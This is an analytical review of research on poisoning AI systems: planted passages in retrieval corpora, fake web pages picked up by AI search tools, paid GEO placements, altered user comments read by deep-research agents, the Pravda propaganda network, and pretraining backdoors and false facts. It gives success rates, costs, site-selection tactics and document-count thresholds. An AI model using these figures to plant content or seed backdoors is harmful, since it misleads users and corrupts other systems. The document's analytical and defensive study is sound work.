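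A flaw in the original passage could explain some of this difference. If that passage doesn't state the false answer clearly, neither do its copies, whereas at least one of six different passages is more likely to. Lee and Kim checked 100 sets of their varied passages by hand, and only 76 met their strict standard for supporting the false answer. They compared copied and varied passages with only one reader model and one mixture of passages, so the sixfold difference may not hold for other systems.

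In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, repetition was enough to change the models' answers. Schuster and colleagues asked the models which of two values was right, while Lee and Kim's models could decline to answer. A test that pushes a model to choose probably overstates how often repetition produces the attacker's answer in ordinary use, where the model can also report that its sources conflict.

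Lee and Kim then gave the varied passages to five reader models with up to 120 billion parameters and asked 2,982 questions. The models gave the attacker's answer only 16% to 22% of the time, even though planted passages outnumbered correct ones by three to one. The rate was higher on a separate set of trivia questions, reaching 36% for GPT-4o mini.

The damage to correct answers was larger. Without an attack, the five models answered between 31% and 47% of the questions correctly. These scores were low partly because the scoring required an exact match. With the six planted passages, they fell to between 12% and 19%. Of the questions Qwen2.5-72B had previously answered correctly, it still answered 30% correctly, gave the attacker's answer to 26%, gave no answer to 31%, and gave some other answer to 12%.

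Adding more fakes also had a limited effect. When the planted passages competed for places in the normal way, about four of the six reached the top ten, and Qwen2.5-72B gave the attacker's answer 17.6% of the time. When all six were included alongside exactly two correct passages, the rate was 21.2%. The share of questions with no answer rose much more, from 14.2% to 36.0%.

The number of planted documents needed to change an answer therefore depends on the attacker's goal. Pages that only make a system decline to answer may be of little use to someone who wants it to say that the Ardmoor library opened in 1947, but they may be enough for someone who just wants to hide the true date. An attack success rate leaves out this second kind of success because it counts only outputs that give the attacker's chosen answer.

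The answer backed by the most documents does not always win. One planted document often beat several honest ones in Chen, He and colleagues' tests, while six usually failed to install their answer against two in Lee and Kim's. The studies used different questions, reader models and scoring, but they also differed in the effort put into the planted text. Chen, He and colleagues' software repeatedly revised each document until it persuaded stand-in models. Lee and Kim's passages came from a small model with 8 billion parameters and were not revised this way. The number of sources affects which answer is likely to win, but a few persuasive documents may have more influence than many mediocre ones.

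Agreement among documents is not a dependable sign of an attack, either. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that looks for influential words repeated across documents. The detector raised false alarms in 13% of ordinary cases and 39% of cases where several honest documents agreed, though the second figure comes from only 17 questions.

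### Direct insertion and newer readers

All of these experiments put the planted documents directly into the collection, so their retrieval rates cover only the final part of p. Chen, He and colleagues, for example, reported a biomedical retrieval rate of 75.7%. If one planted page in five reached the index, that rate would imply an overall p of about 0.15. At $10 an attempt, each page that reached the reader would cost about $66.

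Some attackers in these tests also had information they would lack in practice. Zou and colleagues' attacker knew each question word for word. Qian's attacker had access to the retriever's inner workings, and the planted documents reached its top ten results for 84.6% of questions. On five other retrievers, for which Qian hadn't optimized the documents, the average was 64.7%. An attacker facing a commercial search tool, which rewrites users' questions, would have even less information.

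The simplest setups may also make models easier to fool by hiding where documents come from. Zou and colleagues' prompt, printed in *PoisonedRAG* (2024), supplied the question and the texts and told the model to answer from them or say that it didn't know. It had no separate place for a publisher, date or web address. A model can't favor a town archive over an anonymous blog if it isn't shown the source of either. Showing source names might help, but in Schuster and colleagues' tests, repetition outweighed a government agency's name.

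Most of the models that read the documents in these experiments are old or small. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 date from 2023, and even GPT-4o mini is far behind current models. But a newer model won't necessarily be more resistant. In Chen, He and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the attacker's answer in 85.9% of biomedical cases, compared with 78.3% for GPT-4o mini.

Chen, He and colleagues also tested two planted pages on GPT-5 thinking, a reasoning model with web search. They put the pages on a staged news site and added them to the pool of search results the model could use. For a question about US sanctions, the model cited the planted page alongside official sources and repeated the page's false account of the legal basis.

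The other question concerned a plane crash in Pennsylvania. Reuters had reported that five passengers were injured, while a single planted page on an unknown site claimed that nobody on board was hurt and that two pedestrians were. GPT-5 thinking detected the conflict but favored the planted page, partly because it cited official bulletins, which did not exist. The model treated the Reuters report as one of several evolving early accounts. Two chosen examples can't establish a success rate, and newer models may behave differently.

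## Does a topic's prominence protect it on the live web?

On the live web, an attacker has to find a site that will host a false document, wait for a search tool to discover it, and compete with everything else on the subject. Liu and colleagues tested this whole process in spring 2026 by publishing invented claims on public websites and then asking ten AI search tools about them.

Their results therefore cover the parts of the acceptance probability p that the laboratory tests left out. They provide much less evidence about the flip threshold k\*, because most of the claims had no true answer to displace.

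### Three topics and ten search tools

Liu and colleagues published 27 articles, three on each of nine websites. On each site, one article was about the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an imaginary engineering method, and another was about an imaginary ergonomic keyboard. The third was about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, which people had already discussed at length. Every article contained markers, such as made-up statistics and institute names, that none of the ten tools had produced beforehand.

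Over the next seven days, Liu and colleagues collected 1,004 answers. Of these, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a marker in the text. These figures include days on which a tool had not yet found the articles. To remove that delay, they also did a count that began on the day a tool first cited an article on the topic.

| | Invented concept | Invented product | Much-discussed opinion |
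|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that ever cited an article | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Answers from the first citation onward | 205 | 85 | 85 |
| Share citing a planted article | 62.9% | 36.4% | 18.8% |
| Share containing a planted detail | 32.2% | 4.7% | 3.5% |

The percentages in the table understate the gap between the topics because they exclude tools that never cited the planted articles. If the 1,004 answers were split about evenly between the topics, the articles appeared in roughly 39% of all answers on the concept, 9% on the product and 5% on the opinion.

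Prominence would explain the weak result for the opinion topic, where the planted articles competed with a lot of existing discussion. It can't be the whole explanation, because nobody had written about the keyboard either. It also doesn't fully explain the results for individual tools. Wenxin, from the Chinese company Baidu, cited the planted articles in 64.0% of its answers on the concept and 13.3% of its answers on each of the other two topics. Qwen never cited the concept articles but cited the product articles in 57.1% of its answers.

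Part of the answer may be that a planted page competes with everything relevant to the question, not just with pages about its subject. Liu and colleagues asked how well the keyboard suited a situation, how it compared with alternatives and whether to buy it. A search tool can answer those questions largely from the many pages about real keyboards. It can't do that with a question about what the Cactus Gravity Protocol is. Liu and colleagues say that topic, competition and type of question changed together, so their design can't isolate one cause.

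A follow-up with ten more invented topics gives this idea some support. The researchers published three posts on each topic and collected 210 answers per topic over a week. Nine of the ten produced citations, and across all 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% contained a planted detail. The three product topics, a smart-home device, a toy and a scented storage box, had a combined citation rate of 15.1%. The rate was 39.8% for the other seven, which included shops, a television show and a photography project. The storage box got no citations, apparently because the tools misread its name, but excluding it raises the product rate to only 22.6%.

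The follow-up also gives reason for caution about the main experiment. All ten of its topics started with no coverage, yet their citation rates ranged from 0% to 58.1%. That range is as wide as the gap between the concept and the opinion in the main experiment, which had only one topic of each kind. The evidence that prominence lowers p is therefore suggestive, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

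A tool can also cite a planted article without repeating its claim. For the invented concept, about half as many answers contained a planted detail as cited a planted article. For the keyboard, the ratio was about one to eight. An attacker who wants the false claim in the answer, and not just a link below it, should estimate the cost per answer by dividing by the number of answers that contain a planted detail.

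### The choice of site matters more than the number of posts

Before publishing anything, Liu and colleagues asked the ten tools 120 questions and recorded which websites they cited. The citations were concentrated, with twenty websites supplying 20.5% of DeepSeek's and 70.8% of Wenxin's. On average, about eight of a tool's ten most-cited websites let ordinary users publish something. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing sites, and found low or medium barriers to both on 15.

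They used these measurements to test whether the choice of site mattered. For each of five little-known travel destinations, they wrote two articles of the same length and structure but with conflicting details. They put one on a website that AI tools often cited and the other on one that the tools rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site was the first to appear in AI answers. If the choice of site made no difference, that would happen about 3% of the time.

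The researchers then kept adding articles to the rarely cited sites, trying to get one cited. The best case took 20 posts, while in the worst, 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citation within a week. So one post on the right site did at least as much as 20 elsewhere, though five pairs are too few to establish a general ratio.

Adding posts on a single often-cited site had a smaller effect. Liu and colleagues posted between one and 20 articles there about each of six invented military gadgets and counted how often the ten tools cited them.

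| Posts on the topic | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 24 | 61 | 65 | 80 | 98 | 128 |
| Citations per post | 24 | 30.5 | 13 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

Going from one post to 20 multiplied citations by 5.3. The second post brought the largest single increase, and going from two posts to 20 only about doubled the total. These counts may overstate the benefit of more posts, because one answer can cite several planted posts, and the tenth citation in an answer adds little to the first. Each column covers a different gadget, so some of the differences may come from the gadgets themselves. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the posts at any volume.

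The pattern is roughly what we would expect if the number of sources needed to fake a consensus were capped by how many the system retrieves, and it doesn't fit a system that counts every source on the web.

An attacker who wants to reach many tools may also need to plant a claim on several sites, even if one post is enough for each tool. On average, two of the ten tools shared only about seven of their twenty most-used websites, and the Chinese and English tools mostly drew on separate parts of the web.

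Tools can also keep citing planted posts after the posts are deleted. The researchers deleted all 27 original articles after 11 days. Some tools were still citing them four days later, when the measurements ended, probably from stored copies.

### What $14 bought

Companies now sell this kind of placement as generative engine optimization (GEO), named after search engine optimization. Most GEO is ordinary marketing. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 identifiable GEO companies worldwide and cites a projection that the market will grow from $1.01 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion by 2034.

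Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 providers. Advertised entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in the Chinese market and from $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-language market. Most providers offered to write material and to monitor AI tools' answers about a client. Fewer than half advertised placing posts on several sites. These are the companies' own claims, and the price of a monitoring subscription doesn't indicate how much it costs to change an answer.

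To test one service, the researchers bought its cheapest option for $14 and supplied an invented medical-imaging technique. The seller confirmed payment at 18:16 and by 18:44 had published 13 posts on five sites. At 19:44, the Chinese tool Doubao cited one of them and repeated the planted details in its answer.

That comes to about $1.08 per post. The accounts had previously posted about unrelated businesses, so the seller seems to have been renting out established accounts and spreading their cost over many customers, as private blog networks did in the 2010s. The buyer also got the benefit of the sites' reputations for free, whereas a link farm had to build or buy its own.

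Getting the claim into one AI answer cost about as much as lunch, but the claim had no competition, and a single purchase isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

### The hot-dog champion

The BBC reporter's page about hot-dog eating is the best-known example of an uncontested claim. In the reporter's account, which Schneier reproduces, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools picked up the false ranking within 24 hours, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Some chatbots suggested the page might be a joke, so he added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously.

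The page was on his personal website, yet Liu and colleagues couldn't get their 40 self-hosted posts cited. One reason could be that his site presumably had some history and some links, while theirs had no record of citations. Another could be that a page may not need a good host when it is the only one that answers a question. Nobody else had ever ranked technology journalists by hot-dog eating, whereas the travel destinations were real places with at least some existing coverage.

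The story then became news, and the coverage filled a data void (a question with little credible material about it). A reader of Schneier's blog soon posted an answer from the chatbot Grok that described the reporter as a self-proclaimed champion who had published a deliberately fake article. This is only one answer, from a chatbot that the reporter's account doesn't mention. But it is what we would expect if genuine coverage protects a topic, though here the coverage came from the exposure of the hoax.

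### One editable page and many questions

Heavy discussion of a topic can also help an attacker. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied deep-research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a long report with citations. The searches kept returning the same pages, which weakens the protection an agent might get from reading more pages and running searches the attacker can't predict.

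The researchers gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as canceling a cable subscription or finding a good brunch. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were user-generated content, meaning posts, comments and edits that ordinary account holders can publish. One agent, STORM, found 48 user-generated pages that recurred across differently worded questions about canceling a Comcast subscription, compared with one for weight-loss supplements.

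An attacker can exploit this by commenting on a page that already ranks well, instead of building a new page and getting it ranked. Zhang and colleagues simulated such an attack without changing anything on the web. Their software intercepted the agents' search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the short extract for each chosen page that appeared.

| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report then named the invented item |
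|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 51% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 49–57% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 23–42% |

The ranges in the last column cover attacks on one page, three pages or a whole discussion forum, and the Co-STORM figure is for one page. Multiplying the figures in the Co-STORM row gives an overall success rate of about 31%. Altering more pages raised the chance that a search would return at least one of them, to about 90% for STORM. In other tests, the agents read entire discussion threads in which the planted text made up at most 4% of the words. When a search returned an altered thread, 30% to 53% of the resulting reports still named the invented item.

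So k\* was often one on topics with plenty of genuine discussion. Recommendations are an easy target, though, because a list can include an extra item without dropping the others. In one example, an agent asked about Mexican restaurants near Austin recommended an invented one alongside real ones. A question about the year the Ardmoor library opened has only one answer, so a planted false year would have to replace the true one.

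The type of coverage seems to matter as much as the amount. The supplement questions gave the attacker few recurring pages to alter, probably because searches mostly returned health authorities and similar sources that the public can't edit. The subject mattered too. When a search returned the altered page, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance company in at least two-thirds of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. The researchers suspect that language models are more skeptical of unknown cryptocurrencies.

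All three agents used GPT-4o mini, which is old and small. The simulation also had no moderators to remove the planted text, which favors the attacker. Zhang and colleagues couldn't attack commercial agents without polluting the real web, but they counted those agents' citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's version. An attack through editable pages would presumably have far fewer chances to reach OpenAI's agent, although an agent can read pages that it doesn't cite.

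The researchers added one test after a supplements forum said it was under this kind of attack and had changed its moderation. They adapted 460 questions from real posts about compounds with little good evidence to support them. Altering one page made Co-STORM recommend a nonexistent compound about 10% of the time.

### Small brands and scam shops

Shopping is a more natural comparison because large brands have far more genuine coverage than small ones. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a study in which the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands. Podqi used ordinary questions, such as which websites sell the brand and whether it ships internationally.

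Perplexity included a risky website in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Some of these sites impersonated real shops, some had taken over the names of shops that had closed, and others sold knockoffs. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the user against it.

Smaller brands lost out to scam sites most often. This is consistent with prominence protecting a topic, and the evidence is useful because it concerns real deception and comes from November 2026. But there are other possible explanations. For example, scammers may prefer to imitate small brands, which have less money to get fake shops taken down. Small brands would then do worse because they face more attacks, even if each attack were no more likely to succeed.

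Asking for a brand's regional websites also produced more risky answers than some other questions did. A well-known company may have no official shop in a particular country, so even a prominent brand can have a data void around one detail.

### The Pravda network

The largest known attempt to influence AI answers is probably the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. French investigators traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimates that the network produces at least 3 million articles a year.

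Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and the American Sunlight Project both infer that the articles are really meant for software. On this view, publishing so many articles makes false claims more likely to appear in search results and in the text used to train future models. The American Sunlight Project calls the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

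NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network and found that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test six weeks later and found a rate of 5%. They concluded that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly where reputable sources have written little.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
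|---|---|---|
| Date published or tested | March 2025 | April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions per chatbot | 45, on 15 false claims | 13, each asked eight times |
| Wording | One-third neutral, one-third assuming the claim was true, one-third trying to elicit it | Neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Total answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |

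The two tests found nearly the same rate of chatbots linking to Pravda sites but very different rates of chatbots repeating the claims. Much of that difference probably comes from how the questions were worded and the answers scored. For example, NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social, which he hadn't done, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution.

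One-third of NewsGuard's prompts (150) imitated someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. Across all the prompts, 151 answers repeated a false claim. Not all of these came from malicious prompts, since some of NewsGuard's published examples are neutral questions, but the headline figure is still a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see.

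A separate audit by ISD, a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, put 300 queries to chatbots in five languages and found that the wording of the query mattered. Sources linked to the Russian state appeared in almost a quarter of the answers to malicious queries and just over 10% of the answers to neutral ones.

### How strong is the evidence for data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues asked three questions about famous claims that many news organizations had debunked, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Five more questions came from NewsGuard's report, and another five were about obscure details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia.

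The 96 answers to the famous claims contained no links to Pravda sites. The 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions contained 14, and the 160 answers on obscure details contained 20. The researchers found the difference statistically significant, and it looks like clear evidence that prominence protects a topic.

The study's appendix makes its result less convincing. According to Alyukov and colleagues, all 34 links came from five of the 13 questions, and 28 came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot linked to a Pravda site in all eight of its answers to each of three questions. One chatbot's repeated answers to the same question are close to copies of each other, so the study has closer to 13 independent observations than to 416. If the five questions that attracted links were picked at random from the 13, all three famous claims would be left out about 20% of the time.

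Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim linked to a Pravda site. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to one. Those errors may have come from other websites, Gemini's training or invention, and neither account of the network explains them well.

Later events fit the data-void account somewhat better. UTS (2025) reports that when a researcher informally asked two of NewsGuard's questions again in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. One of the claims was the Truth Social ban, which six of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's test had repeated. NewsGuard's publicity may have helped fill the void, but the companies could also have blocked the network's sites or improved their models, which would produce the same result.

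The most recent large audit used 50 lurid claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human-rights group founded by the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Researchers at the British think tank Demos put questions about the claims to five models in English, German and French. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected or debunked it in some way.

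A few obscure articles could therefore do about as well as a network that publishes millions. This is evidence against volume being the main cause, although other pro-Kremlin outlets had repeated at least one of the claims. The tests also used small or older models. OpenAI replied that its model in the tests had been retired and was never the version used in ChatGPT.

The Demos researchers attribute the result partly to technical features that made the outlet's pages more visible to AI tools. The critical blog post *Haversack of RAG*, by flyingpenguin, accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about made-up stories roughly one time in six, but disputes that the audit shows deliberate rigging. The criticism seems fair about cause, which would be better tested by comparing otherwise identical pages with and without those features.

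### Flooding may buy breadth

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Lawfare argues that some failures are unintended consequences of false stories spreading widely, and that others result from direct attempts to corrupt AI systems. A campaign can also succeed through data voids without its operators knowing where those voids are. Someone who publishes 3 million articles across every subject in the news will accidentally become the main source on a few obscure questions.

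The flip threshold, k\*, could be one or two for each of those questions, however many articles the network publishes. Publishing more would then increase the number of questions the network can affect, but make little difference to any particular one. Alyukov and colleagues object that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas this one translates everything indiscriminately. This is good evidence that the operators don't intend to exploit voids, but indiscriminate publishing would still fill voids.

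The network's material also reaches sites with better reputations. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to it in Wikipedia articles and in user-written notes on misleading X posts. Since AI tools cite some websites far more than others, one such link may help the network more than thousands of its own pages.

Other operations seem to be moving in that direction. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* reports that leaked documents from a sanctioned Moscow firm describe a plan for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks meant to shape what search engines and AI systems treat as fact. The documents don't show whether the plan worked.

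Strictly speaking, grooming means influencing a model through its training data, and none of these audits tested that separately. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search the web, so a false answer could have come from either training or search. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl, a public web archive widely used for training, held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The large open model that DFRLab tested had finished training before most of those articles were published.

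### A test that would separate the two accounts

An experiment would have to vary the number of planted pages and the number of honest pages independently. Researchers could invent a few hundred harmless facts and, for each one, randomly choose how many planted pages give a false version (say one, five or 25) and how many honest pages give the true version (say none, one, five or 25). All the pages would go on comparable websites, and the questions would be neutral.

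If flooding works, false answers should rise with the number of planted pages even when there are plenty of honest ones. If data voids are the explanation, the first few honest pages should remove most of the false answers, and planted pages beyond the first few should make little difference. Asking every question with web search on and off, in models trained before and after the pages were published, would show whether false answers come from search results or from training.

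Liu and colleagues' test with one to 20 posts comes closest to the full experiment, but it had only one topic at each volume and no honest pages. Results varied so much across their ten follow-up topics, despite identical treatment, that the full experiment would need many topics in each of the twelve combinations. With 25 topics per combination, it would require 300 invented facts and about 5,400 pages.

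A version that takes less work could use debunkings that happen anyway, since fact-checkers debunk only some of the network's claims. Researchers could ask the same models the same neutral questions every day, and compare answers before and after each debunking with answers about similar claims not yet debunked. If the models started repeating the debunked claims much less often, but not the others, that would favor the data-void explanation, as long as the network kept publishing both kinds at the same rate and the AI companies didn't block its sites in the meantime.

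## How many planted documents change what a model learns in training?

Planted pages can affect AI answers long after search engines stop returning them, because developers may collect them as training text for later models. In a pretraining-time attack, k\* is the number of planted documents that must reach the training text to change what the model learns.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement of k\* in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted a backdoor rather than a false claim. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

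### The 250-document experiment

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so larger models were trained on more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model size and training set, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the text. They ran each setup three times, which produced 72 models.

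Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers tested each model on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output, roughly how hard each token is to predict. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably degraded.

With 250 planted documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The threshold therefore lies between 100 and 250, and the researchers tested no numbers in that range.

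The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The backdoor worked about equally well in both, despite the 22-fold difference in share. In earlier research, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, that share would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the size they used.

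It is less certain whether 250 documents would still be enough for today's largest models. Even the biggest run used less than a tenth as many tokens as Dolma, an open training corpus from 2024 with three trillion tokens.

### Why the count mattered and the share did not

A model learns through many small corrections to its weights. It can learn what follows the trigger only from documents that contain the trigger, and only the planted documents do. A larger corpus adds billions of corrections about other subjects, but none of them trains the model to write normally after the trigger.

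Suppose a phrase appears in k planted documents, which all continue it the same way, and in g honest ones, which continue it differently. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the planted continuation a probability of k/(k + g). For a rare trigger, g is zero, so the probability is 1 however large the corpus is. The number of examples a model needs to learn the association at all then determines k\*.

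Clean text could still weaken the backdoor indirectly, because the model might forget a planted document while it trains on everything else. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models compensate by learning more from each example. They also took versions of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from about a quarter of the way through its original training, halfway through and almost at the end, and trained each one to switch from English to German after a trigger. Four batches of planted text were enough every time, so the amount of clean text the model had already trained on made little difference.

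Those four batches held about 4,100 planted sequences, far more than 250. Training updates the model only once per batch, so packing planted examples together wastes most of them. The figure of 250 is specific to one behavior and one way of spreading the documents. The more general finding is that the number needed doesn't have to grow with the corpus.

A rare trigger behaves like a topic that no other document mentions. The Ardmoor library comes close, because almost no other text mentions it. But a false opening date for the Eiffel Tower competes with every document that gives the right one. In the simple frequency model, the false date needs as many documents as the true date to reach a probability of one half, which is the proportional pattern. The backdoor experiment can't show whether real models follow this pattern.

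### Planted preferences between well-known brands

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion without a trigger. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short exchanges that favored one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favoring the promoted brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

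Graf and colleagues report their results by the share of training text that was planted, but their figures also allow a rough comparison by count. Every model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a model with 0.01% planted text was trained on about as much of it as a model ten times larger with 0.001%. The table pairs models trained on similar amounts of planted text, although the larger model in each pair was trained on 9 to 11 times as much text overall. The other columns show how many percentage points the planted text added to the preference for the promoted brand.

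| Planted tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | +9.5 (65 million parameters) | +11.1 (709 million) |
| About 560,000 | +16.0 (150 million) | +11.2 (1.3 billion) |
| About 2.7 million | +18.6 (65 million) | +17.6 (709 million) |
| About 5.6 million | +20.1 (150 million) | +18.7 (1.3 billion) |

In three of the four pairs, the two models shifted by nearly the same amount. The larger model had presumably trained on around ten times as many honest mentions of the brands, so the number of planted documents seems to matter more than their share, even for names that are common on the web.

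This doesn't settle the question for facts. Honest pages rarely say that Citroën is no better than Renault on rough roads, so the clean text contained little that directly contradicted the planted text. The larger models may also have learned more from each example. The effect was only partial, as the preference for the promoted brand rose from a little over 50% to just over 70%, and beyond a certain point more planted text added little.

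Zhang and colleagues had used similar brand comparisons in 2024, but they trained models of every size on the same amount of text. A fixed share of planted documents was therefore also a fixed count, so their design can't separate the effect of share from the effect of count.

### False facts against true ones

In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues linked a model's recall of a fact to the number of relevant documents in its training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the same relationship holds in several languages, appears early in training and grows stronger. These studies don't measure how many false documents it takes to displace a true fact.

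Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training small existing models on true and false statements about the capitals of 43 countries. In the main version of the experiment, every country had 465 true statements, and 11 countries also had up to 1,000 false ones, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". With 500 false statements, models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters each preferred the false capital in 18 of 33 cases. With 1,000, they preferred it in every case.

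If the models simply counted the new statements, they would switch at 466 false ones, so the result looks close to proportional. But Tian and Rizoiu did not measure the threshold at several levels of true support, though they left out the true statements in a few other runs, so we can't tell from their results whether it rises in proportion. The models had also presumably read far more than 465 true statements about France in their original training. If every statement had counted equally, 1,000 false ones should not have been enough. The false statements probably had more effect because they came last and made up 21% to 35% of the new training text, far more than an attacker could expect in pretraining.

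Further training on other subjects did not remove the false capitals. In one test, the models named a false capital on 121 of 165 prompts before more training that left those countries out, and on 146 afterward. Training on the true statements made the models prefer the true capital in 163 of 165 comparisons. A large corpus may therefore do little to protect a fact unless it contains text about that fact.

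Whether an attack has succeeded also depends on how researchers question the model. Across eight models, 1,000 false statements raised the preference for the false capital to at least 95.8% on direct questions. Tian and Rizoiu then had each model answer seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule picked a capital from the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training, so the models had learned the false fact but often failed to use it when answering these questions.

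Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police took legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 over allegedly deliberate fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on text that included 100 passages from such posts, which made up less than 2% of the new text. Afterwards, 15 of the model's 36 answers contained the claim of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other eight.

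In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Daniel Alber and colleagues had clinicians judge passages from poisoned and clean models without knowing which was which. The review measured harm in the models' writing, not how many false documents it takes to outweigh a given number of true ones.

Less plausible claims seem to need more documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained existing models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 synthetic documents that supported a false claim. Models typically adopted the claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which is 8 to 40 times the number in the backdoor experiment. Variety also mattered for the least plausible claims. For one of them, reducing the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered the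 model's agreement with the claim from 80% to 50%. An implausible claim presumably contradicts more of the model's earlier training data, so the result fits the idea that genuine support raises k\*, though plausibility is only a loose substitute for a count of true statements.

### One false statement for each true one

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* controlled the ratio exactly by giving each mathematics problem one correct and one incorrect solution. The largest basic model preferred correct solutions when the errors were random, but not when the incorrect solutions all followed one consistent false rule. With the consistent rule, the correct solution received between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, depending on model size, and the gap from 50% was mostly due to differences in solution length. In small models, then, a consistent falsehood can be about as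 probable as the truth when the two appear equally often. With a different kind of false rule, the correct solution received 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model, so the balance depends partly on the falsehood.

Writing style can also affect which of two conflicting claims a model prefers. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on conflicting biographies of invented people, with five texts for each version. The model preferred the version in newspaper style to the one in social media style 60.7% of the time, and the version with correct spelling to the one with poor spelling 59.5% of the time.

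The same researchers then invented two groups of newspapers and had one group agree with the rest of the training text more often. The model learned to prefer that group's claims about other people too. This resembles truth discovery, although nobody programmed the model to estimate reliability. A planted claim might therefore carry more weight if it comes from a source that is accurate about everything else.

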